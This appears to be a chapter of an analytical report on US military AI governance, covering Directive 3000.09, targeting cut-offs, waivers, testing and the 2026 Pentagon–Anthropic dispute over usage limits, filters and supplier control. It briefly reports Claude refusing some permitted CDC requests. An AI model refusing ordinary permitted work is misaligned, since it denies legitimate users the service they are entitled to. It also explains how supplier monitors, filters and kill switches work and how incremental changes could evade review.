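| **Cut-offs** | The owner, within any minimum standards set under the research and engineering chief | The engineers who tune the model | The commander's staff if the software offers a setting, otherwise the owner and supplier |
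| **Weights** | The commander, who answers for priorities | Staff who rank the aims, and programmers who turn ranks into numbers | The commander's staff or the supplier, depending on where the number is stored |
| **Constraints** | Congress, through law; the president, the secretary and commanders, through rules of engagement | Lawyers and staff who draft the rules, and engineers who decide whether the software enforces them | Whoever issued the rule; the owner and supplier for the code |
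| **Acceptance tests** | The research and engineering chief during development, and the operational test director for realistic trials | Programme offices and test teams, who choose the cases | The same officials, who can order new tests |

A commander can add a clinic to a no-strike list within minutes. But if the software only draws a blue outline around the clinic, the other chain has to change the code before the software can block a strike there.

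### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced a version from 2012. Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Breaking Defense reported when the directive came out that it does not ban any particular weapon.

The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It describes how officials can approve autonomous weapons, which by definition need no permission to fire once activated. The human judgement may come earlier, when a commander chooses the area, the hours and the kind of target. A Pentagon official said in June, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the text contains no such requirement.

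The phrase has no formal definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate. The right level depends on what the weapon does, how much time there is and how it might fail. There is a good case for this flexibility. If twelve missiles will reach a ship in 30 seconds and an operator needs five seconds to judge each one, she can judge only six. A rule requiring her to approve each interception would let the other six hit the ship. The same rule might cause few problems for a drone hunting lorries.

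Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for human input; that its targeting logic accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target; and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

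Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons, where a person selects the target, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as missiles.

The directive sets no minimum thresholds for risk or reliability. Testing must reach a "sufficient standard", and the risk of unintended attacks must fall to "acceptable levels". A glossary note adds that this does not mean minimizing risk by never engaging targets. That is sensible, since a weapon that never fires would otherwise score best, like Hitch's convoys in harbour. But someone must then decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable for each successful one. The research and engineering chief oversees the setting of the thresholds.

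When a weapon goes through senior review, the three officials must verify that its design meets the directive's standard of appropriate judgement, so in effect they decide what level is appropriate. When a weapon is exempt, the service that owns it decides. Critics who object that the directive gives nobody this job are therefore only half right. A better objection is that neither the officials nor the service has to state the level they found appropriate in a form that anyone could test. A weapon could fail a requirement such as "An operator who sees a mistaken attack begin can stop it within four seconds in 95 trials out of 100."

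A working group supports the senior officials and, when a service asks, advises it on whether its weapon needs their review. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from four parts of the Joint Staff. The services that build the weapons, the regional commanders and the offices concerned with civilian harm have no representatives in the group.

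The directive also covers later changes. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. A series of small changes could avoid this review. For example, a service could lower a weapon's cut-off from 0.95 to 0.85 in ten updates of 0.01 each. No single update looks substantial, but the original cut-off treats a wrong strike as 19 times as harmful as a miss, and the final one treats it as less than 6 times as harmful. Reviewers could prevent this by comparing each update with the version they approved instead of with the previous update.

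How officials classify a weapon matters as much as how they review it. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. In a Just Security example, a swarm of drones is sent against such a formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones are allowed to search the area for individual tanks, they start to resemble an autonomous weapon, but it is unclear whether the operator's original selection still covers those tanks.

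Maven's target nominations do not need senior review under the directive, however officials classify the software. If Maven is not a weapon, the directive does not cover it. If lawyers treated it as part of a weapon, that weapon would be semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt, because a person would still select each target. The directive may require six senior approvals for a missile that chooses its own target, but it requires none for software that nominates thousands of targets for a person to accept.

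### The overdue revision

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 version appears to be the latest one available to the public. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to ask what a fast revision might weaken, including protections against friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also raised the possibility that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident on an ally's territory so that the ally closes its bases to US forces. That risk is a reason to value slow testing even for someone who cares only about military power. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less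 worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

A weapon's reliability would not show whether its designers' judgement was sound. The weapon can do exactly what they intended every time and still use a cut-off that most commanders would reject if they knew it.

### The unpublished targeting doctrine

The Pentagon had already made another unannounced revision in April 2026, when it approved new joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to attack. The new doctrine is unclassified but not public, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News reviewed the new text, and The Straits Times carried its account in *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

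A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output, calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying them, and adds material on reducing civilian harm. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use.

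The Pentagon replied, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision was the product of several years' work. The Pentagon's reply does not contradict the doctrine, because it describes current practice and the chapter concerns the future.

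Moving an operator from initiating strikes to monitoring them changes what happens when she does nothing. Suppose software nominates 100 targets an hour, 10% of them wrong, and she has time to check 40 and catches every error among those. If each strike needs her approval, the force hits 36 real targets and no wrong ones. If strikes go ahead unless she objects, it hits 90 real targets and 6 wrong ones. Switching to monitoring therefore adds 54 real targets and 6 mistakes, which reduces the expected loss only if a wrong strike is less than nine times as bad as a miss. A commander who makes that switch is making the same kind of judgement as an engineer who lowers a cut-off, though the model stays the same.

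### Waivers and the cost of refusing

Under Directive 3000.09, any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Hegseth's January AI strategy allowed broader waivers by creating a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

The directive is Pentagon policy, not statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it, including its testing rules. The two documents do not make clear whose decision would prevail if the deputy secretary refused a waiver and the board wanted to grant one. There is no public record of the board waiving any part of the directive. The board still affects negotiations over testing, because a programme manager who objects to a test can now appeal to it, while a tester who thinks a requirement is too weak has no equivalent board to ask for a stronger one.

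Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September, biases individual decisions in a similar way. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises the memorandum, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon later issued a corrected copy.

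Much of this is reasonable. A base without defences is in danger while it waits for approval, and under the memorandum a delivery counts as a success only once operators can use the system lawfully and safely. But under the reported terms, officials have to explain only refusals. An official who is unsure will find it easier to approve, so stopping a system takes more evidence even though the written safety standard has not changed. Asking for a short signed reason for approvals as well as refusals would remove this bias, but it would add paperwork.

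### A command that buys, tests and fights

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the two chains of authority closer together. Hegseth began in the summer by creating a manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to him (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he ordered Project Agincourt to prepare a full command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reports that the project's leaders want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to send Trump a nominee to lead it by 7 January. If Congress does not grant the powers they want, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

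According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create a command under existing law but may need legislation to give it authority over its own budget and purchasing. A defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would authorise a similar command with its own budget line and authority over operational tests.

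This arrangement would let a commander who found a cut-off too low order the engineers to raise it, and a unit that reported a fault could have new software within days. The danger is that the officer who promised the weapon, spent money on it and needs it for the next operation would also decide whether it had passed. The project's leaders say the command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", and a test designed around that aim would naturally compare the cost of a drone with the cost of what it destroys. An outside tester would be freer to examine what else the drone hit.

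### Testers as setters of criteria

Suppliers build systems that testers will accept. If a trial range contains only tanks and empty desert, engineers have little reason to teach a model to recognise a school next to a barracks. The choice of test cases therefore shapes what the model learns, much as a labelling guide does. The number of trials also matters.

When a weapon passes *n* independent trials with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below *r* only if (1 − *r*)ⁿ is 0.05 or less. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes 29 trials, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995. If the budget covers only 30 trials, the tester can't enforce a 1% limit, even if the written requirement sets one, because a weapon that fails in one use out of twenty would pass all 30 about a fifth of the time. Simulation can add trials cheaply, but only for conditions its programmers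 thought to include.

Cuts to testing also change the criteria. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the services would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees standards for realistic trials of autonomous weapons, evaluates whether the larger programmes have met them, and directs what further testing a weapon needs when its software changes. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff, arguing that much of its work was redundant. Some of it may have been, but the workload grows with every software update, and Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models adds to it.

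Testers also tend to join late. *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* (Jamison, 2025) summarises a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The GAO found that Pentagon policies leave out involving testers early, a practice that leading companies use to deliver complex products faster. A tester who joins at the start can point out that a proposed requirement cannot be measured, before the only options left are to apply it or complain.

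GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which covers federal agencies in general, found that companies had in some cases introduced AI to agencies that had no specific AI requirements. The easiest standard for such an agency to adopt is the supplier's own account of what its product does well.

NSPM-11 ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. The defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence were to submit them to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Common methods would let two services compare results for the same model. The National Security Agency's role suggests an emphasis on security, meaning whether an enemy can corrupt, steal or disable a system. A model could pass every security test and still treat a civil defence worker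 as a fighter, because that error comes from a label rather than an attack. The memorandum also lets the officials who write the methods classify them, so outsiders may never learn what they are.

Pentagon policy treats AI-written changes more cautiously. Under rules that took effect on 8 September, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, and teams must record which models and significant datasets they used (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). Those records would help an investigator trace a bad value to its origin, but human approval of AI-generated changes does not help when a person enters the bad value.

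### What the auditors found

A GAO report of 14 October 2026 examined how far the Pentagon applies its "responsible AI" tenets to its projects. The Pentagon adopted the six tenets in 2021, and they cover matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. The auditors surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials on four projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, and officials on six had identified risks in using it in an operational environment.

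The auditors selected the ten projects from more than 300, so the sample is small and not random. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Some projects were also at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are harder to excuse, because an official who does not know whether anyone will monitor a system in use cannot know who would notice if its cut-off became wrong.

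The tenets have little force of their own. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memorandum, not a department instruction. For weapons, however, Directive 3000.09 requires AI to be consistent with the Pentagon's plan for carrying out the tenets, and senior reviewers must check that it is. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April.

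In February, the office responsible for this work had filled three of its ten posts. A council meant to coordinate the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department told the auditors that collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* mentions inconsistent interpretations of the guidance as one problem that a lapsed council would leave unresolved. The council still has no charter setting out who does what, although it was supposed to adopt one under the Department of Defense's own plan. The Pentagon agreed to write the charter and address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October.

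After a reorganisation, the chief digital and AI office, which contains the responsible-AI staff, now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* traces the earlier arrangement to a wish to give the office more power. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, argues in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move has let it concentrate on delivering AI faster. That may be true, but the move also makes one under secretary responsible for speeding adoption, overseeing test metrics, supervising the office that writes AI test guidance and approving autonomous weapons for development, so conflicts between those duties are argued out within one official's staff.

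### What Congress has added

Congress has so far focused on finding out what the Pentagon decides. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. This makes a quiet waiver riskier for whoever signs it. But 30 days is a long time in a war whose first day included more than 1,000 strikes. The law also refers to waivers "under" the directive, so if the board waived a testing rule using its own authority, the Pentagon might argue that it had nothing to report. Congress could close that gap by requiring notice of any exemption from the directive, whoever grants it.

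The same act created a team to assess AI models across the department and gave it until June 2027 to produce a common assessment framework. This could matter more than the notices, because someone would have to write down what counts as good performance for each use. Programme offices now often judge a model by whatever evidence they have. The team's influence will depend on whether an office can still field a model that does badly in the assessment.

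The Senate committee's bill for 2027 goes further. NOTUS reported in June that it would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill had not reached the Senate floor then, and the final act was still pending in October, so none of this was law yet.

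Although the bill does not define the vague phrase either, putting it into a statute would protect it, because the waiver board can't set aside a statutory requirement and a later secretary can't delete one by signing a memorandum. The bill would also apply the phrase to planning attacks as well as designing weapons, so it could reach tools like Maven. But it includes no test for whether a system meets the requirement. Congress could leave the level of judgement to the Pentagon and still require officials to state, for each system, what the operator must be able to see and stop, and to report how often operators managed it in trials.

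### Britain, NATO and China

Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon has plenty of leading officials but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times reports. Britain has tried to deal with that problem by making specific officials responsible. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's rulebook for dependable AI, published in November 2024, requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers and to refer the riskiest projects to higher officials or ministers. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the training, risk management and lines of accountability being built around these officers.

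An engineer who doubts a labelling guide therefore has a specific person to ask. That person must still decide the answer, because JSP 936 sets out a process but no cut-off. The British system also places the responsible officer inside the organisation that wants the AI, which helps the officer learn about problems early but makes it harder to stop a favoured project.

NATO agreed six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Member states apply them through their own procedures. All of them could sign because the principles do not decide the difficult cases. For example, a targeting aid could satisfy them equally well with a cut-off of 0.8 or 0.99. This gap matters more in practice since the alliance bought its own version of Maven in 2025, because the 32 governments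 can interpret a principle differently while their officers see the same yellow boxes on a shared screen.

Much less is known about China. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, and Chinese diplomats have told other governments that weapons should remain under human control. China has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that specifies who must approve an autonomous weapon or what tests it must pass. NSPM-11 asserts that US competitors use military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no evidence. Secrecy makes the claim hard to confirm or refute. A centralised party may well keep tight control of its weapons for its own reasons, but it could do so and still accept far more civilian deaths than a NATO government would.

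### Central control and commanders' discretion

Lavender's reported quotas and the rush before the Minab strike are arguments for setting cut-off values centrally. Commanders under pressure for more targets have a reason to lower a cut-off, while an official in the capital who set it months earlier is not under that pressure. Central values also keep test results relevant, because a system that testers approved at 0.95 has not been tested at the other cut-offs brigades might choose.

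Commanders know things that officials in the capital do not, such as that the enemy has started painting its lorries white or that refugees have filled a valley that was empty last week. Directive 3000.09 partly accounts for such changes by requiring proof, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a cut-off combines a judgement about harm with a prediction about the facts. If the defence secretary rules that striking a civilian by mistake is nine times as bad as missing a fighter, then, leaving bystanders aside, a strike requires at least a 90% probability that the target is a fighter. With the software that flags 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians, a flagged person has a 91% chance of being a fighter in a district where 10% of adults are fighters, so the flag alone just meets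 the standard. Where 2% are fighters, the chance is only 65%, and staff need more evidence. The secretary can apply the same ruling in both districts, but local staff have to supply the share of fighters in each.

So officials in the capital can set the ratio while commanders update the facts. This works only if the software stores the two separately, rather than combining them in a single slider marked "confidence". An officer who wants more targets could also abuse the arrangement by claiming that the share of fighters in a district has risen from 2% to 10%, and the flag would then be enough to justify a strike. The estimate therefore needs a recorded source and a check by someone who is not accountable for the number of targets.

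Another option is to let commanders raise a cut-off themselves but require approval from above to lower it. This suits attacks on people, where the main danger is that pressure will push the cut-off down. It works poorly for missile defence, because raising the cut-off there means intercepting fewer doubtful tracks, one of which may be a missile heading for the ship. Even for attacks on people, sending requests upwards protects civilians only if the person at the top sometimes refuses. Rumsfeld never refused a request during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

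## What suppliers build in and what governments demand

A defence secretary can rule that striking a civilian by mistake is nine times as bad as missing a combatant, but a language model has no setting for that ratio. The company that trained the model has already shaped how it answers questions about such trade-offs. In 2026 the Pentagon fought one supplier in two courts over the limits that a company may place on its model, and the US government wrote new purchasing rules to restrict those limits.

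### How a company shapes a model

The supplier was Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude language models. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in unusual detail how much control Anthropic has over Claude Gov.

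Training is the deepest layer, and it usually follows written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Customers can read both documents, but models do not always follow them, so customers still have to test the models they buy.

Filters are separate software that screens requests and answers. On the commercial version of Claude, they can intervene while someone is using the model. Claude Gov has only a monitor, which gives each request a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

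A usage policy is a list of things the customer promises not to do. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court called these prohibitions "purely contractual" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

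Updates can change the other layers. Anthropic cannot alter Claude Gov or shut it down once it is installed. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone relies on it.

| Layer | What a government customer can see | How the customer can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and written principles | Any published principles, and the model's answers in tests | Ask for a new model, or retrain the model if it has the means |
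| Filters | Depends on who runs them | Run them itself, or get the supplier to change them |
| Usage policy | All of it | Negotiate |
| Updates | Test results for the new version | Refuse or delay the new version |

A contract can change only what the parties are able to change on demand. They can agree to delete a usage policy or switch off a filter, but their agreement does not remove behavior that the model learned in training. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial model. A contract clause permitting the work would not have stopped the refusals, so Anthropic and its partners had to change the set-up.

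Conversely, Claude Gov might well carry out a task that the usage policy forbade, and Anthropic might never find out.

Customers have more control over open-weight models, whose developers release the trained parameters. *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, argues that such models let the government test for bias and enforce rules of engagement. The government can retrain them without asking anyone. Inspecting them helps less than the commentary implies, because even with the parameters, nobody can look up how much weight a model gives to civilian lives.

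### Anthropic's two refusals

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

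Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A model that passed a hard enough test would resolve the objection to autonomous warfare, but much of the objection to surveillance would remain, because a more capable model makes surveillance more powerful.

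Michael said in February that the Pentagon had no intention of using AI for either purpose, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon CTO Confirms Work With Anthropic Is 'Under Review'*. If so, the two bans would have restricted it little in practice, and the dispute was about who may impose them. Michael did have a practical worry, since a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's permission. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

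The Pentagon also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The executive had raised the matter with a software supplier, but the record does not show what the concern was. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

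On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous products out of government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the label would imply that Claude is too dangerous for the government to use, while invoking the act would imply that the government can't do without it.

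Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, but he accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said troops would never be hostage to "the ideological whims of Big Tech". Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That same day, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here".

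### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day Trump cut Anthropic off. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". But the contract lets the Pentagon use the model for "all lawful purposes", much the same phrase that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI tried to protect its limits by deploying the model only in the cloud, running and updating the filters at its own discretion, and having staff with security clearances work alongside the government.

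The contract prohibits less than the red lines do. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every shot, so the clause may forbid very little. Keeping the model in the cloud is a stronger restriction, because a drone that loses its data link cannot query it. While the link works, the drone could still use the model unless a filter or a person stopped it.

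On 2 March the two sides added a ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from companies. Covering purchased data closes one gap, since such data can reveal a great deal about people whom nobody has a warrant to watch. However, because of the word "intentionally", the ban does not seem to cover the accidental collection that worried Amodei.

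In a leaked memo, Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". That looks too harsh if OpenAI has described its system accurately, because a filter that can block a request does more than an unenforceable promise. The Pentagon expelled Anthropic, which could not interfere with Claude Gov once it was installed, and signed with OpenAI, whose filter gives it more power over a running system than Anthropic ever had.

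OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked for other companies to get the same terms. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, according to To Vima's Greek-language report *ΗΠΑ* (2026). Many of the companies have said that their tools will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Such a statement gives little assurance until the company says what, if anything, enforces it, such as a contract term or a filter.

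### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The law at issue in California covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and gave Anthropic final judgment on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

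By then the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could tamper with an installed model, and argued instead that the company might secretly train a later version to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Any supplier could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

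The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. This law covers technology that "any person" might manipulate, and the majority decided that it does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why".

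According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's legal analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for the majority that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report carried by Formosa Deportiva, quotes her as writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

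The majority's reasoning applies to every major supplier, not just Anthropic, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI has said publicly that it will not give the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off". If deliberately limiting what a model will do counts as manipulation, OpenAI does it too, and may avoid the same label only by staying on good terms with the secretary.

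On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because since 2018 the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

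### "Any lawful use" and objectivity benchmarks

Hegseth had ordered a general version of the disputed clause before the break with Anthropic. The Department of War's AI strategy of 9 January required every contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" wording by 8 July. That wording deals with usage policies, but the strategy was also meant to influence training, by ruling out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses".

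To enforce this, the chief digital and AI office had 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying models. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any, so outsiders cannot tell whether the benchmarks exist, what they test, or whether a supplier has lost a sale because of them.

A benchmark could usefully test part of the job. Testers could ask factual questions with known answers, such as the range of a missile, and count the errors. They could also describe a border clash between two countries, swap only the countries' names, and check whether the advice changes. But a model could pass both tests while recommending far too much force to everyone. A benchmark that also scored how a model weighs delay against civilian deaths would measure agreement with the benchmark's builders, as ASIMOV's does on proportionality.

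### The ban on supplier control

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum issued in June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a ban on "kill switches". Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Breaking Defense read the memorandum as a message to Anthropic, but with a waiver allowed for Claude Mythos, a newer model that the National Security Agency was already using.

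Claude Gov already met the technical part of this rule, since Anthropic could not alter it after installation. OpenAI's published terms are harder to reconcile with the rule. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its filters, which can prevent a use by blocking requests. Unless the parties have changed those terms since March, the government would have to take over the filters, approve changes to them, or grant a waiver.

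The rule against unapproved changes is sound, because a unit that has trained with one version of a model should not discover during a battle that it has another. But approval is only useful if the test is good, and an overall score can hide a large change. Suppose the old model and its replacement each get 450 of 500 yes-or-no test cases right but have no errors in common. Both score 90%, yet 100 answers have changed. If the old errors were missed lorries and the new ones are clinics marked as depots, an official who looks only at the score will approve a much more dangerous model.

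The rule also says little about the values a company trains into a model before delivery. The memorandum says nobody should develop AI for national security to "embed ideological bias", but it does not define the term.

### The October contract templates

In contract language issued on 20 October, the Pentagon asked suppliers to disclose more about those values. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes two principles from an executive order of July 2025. "Truth-seeking" means a model should put factual accuracy first and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate its answers in favour of an ideological position.

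Suppliers may have to provide their usage policies, documentation of the model and a way to report bad outputs. For riskier systems, officials can ask about training, evaluations and filters. A company that resells another developer's model may have to disclose the instructions, filters and extra training it has added. This is useful because a targeting company's hidden instruction to "prioritise speed" could matter as much as anything the original developer did.

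When an official gives written notice of an output that seems to break the principles, the supplier has 15 business days to respond. If it refuses to correct the fault, the department can treat the refusal as a breach of contract. Three weeks is reasonable for a slanted briefing paper but far too slow as a safety measure for a model that helps choose targets.

The templates may not apply to such a model anyway. The Vanguard USA points out that they are based on White House budget office rules that exempt national security systems, though the rules encourage agencies to follow them for those systems where practicable. It adds that it is unclear how the Pentagon's version treats such systems. Officials can also adapt the wording to each purchase. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports a concern that they will apply such broad language unevenly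 and deter smaller companies.

### Who should decide

The government's case rests on accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses force but not a software company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier means no harm. This case is persuasive against a company that wants to approve uses during an operation or change a model in secret.

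It is much weaker against a limit the company states before the sale. A lorry maker that refuses to build armed lorries has no veto over the army, which can buy them elsewhere. Hegseth said at the February meeting that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". A refusal would come closer to a veto if the company's model were far ahead of the rest, or if every supplier refused the same thing.

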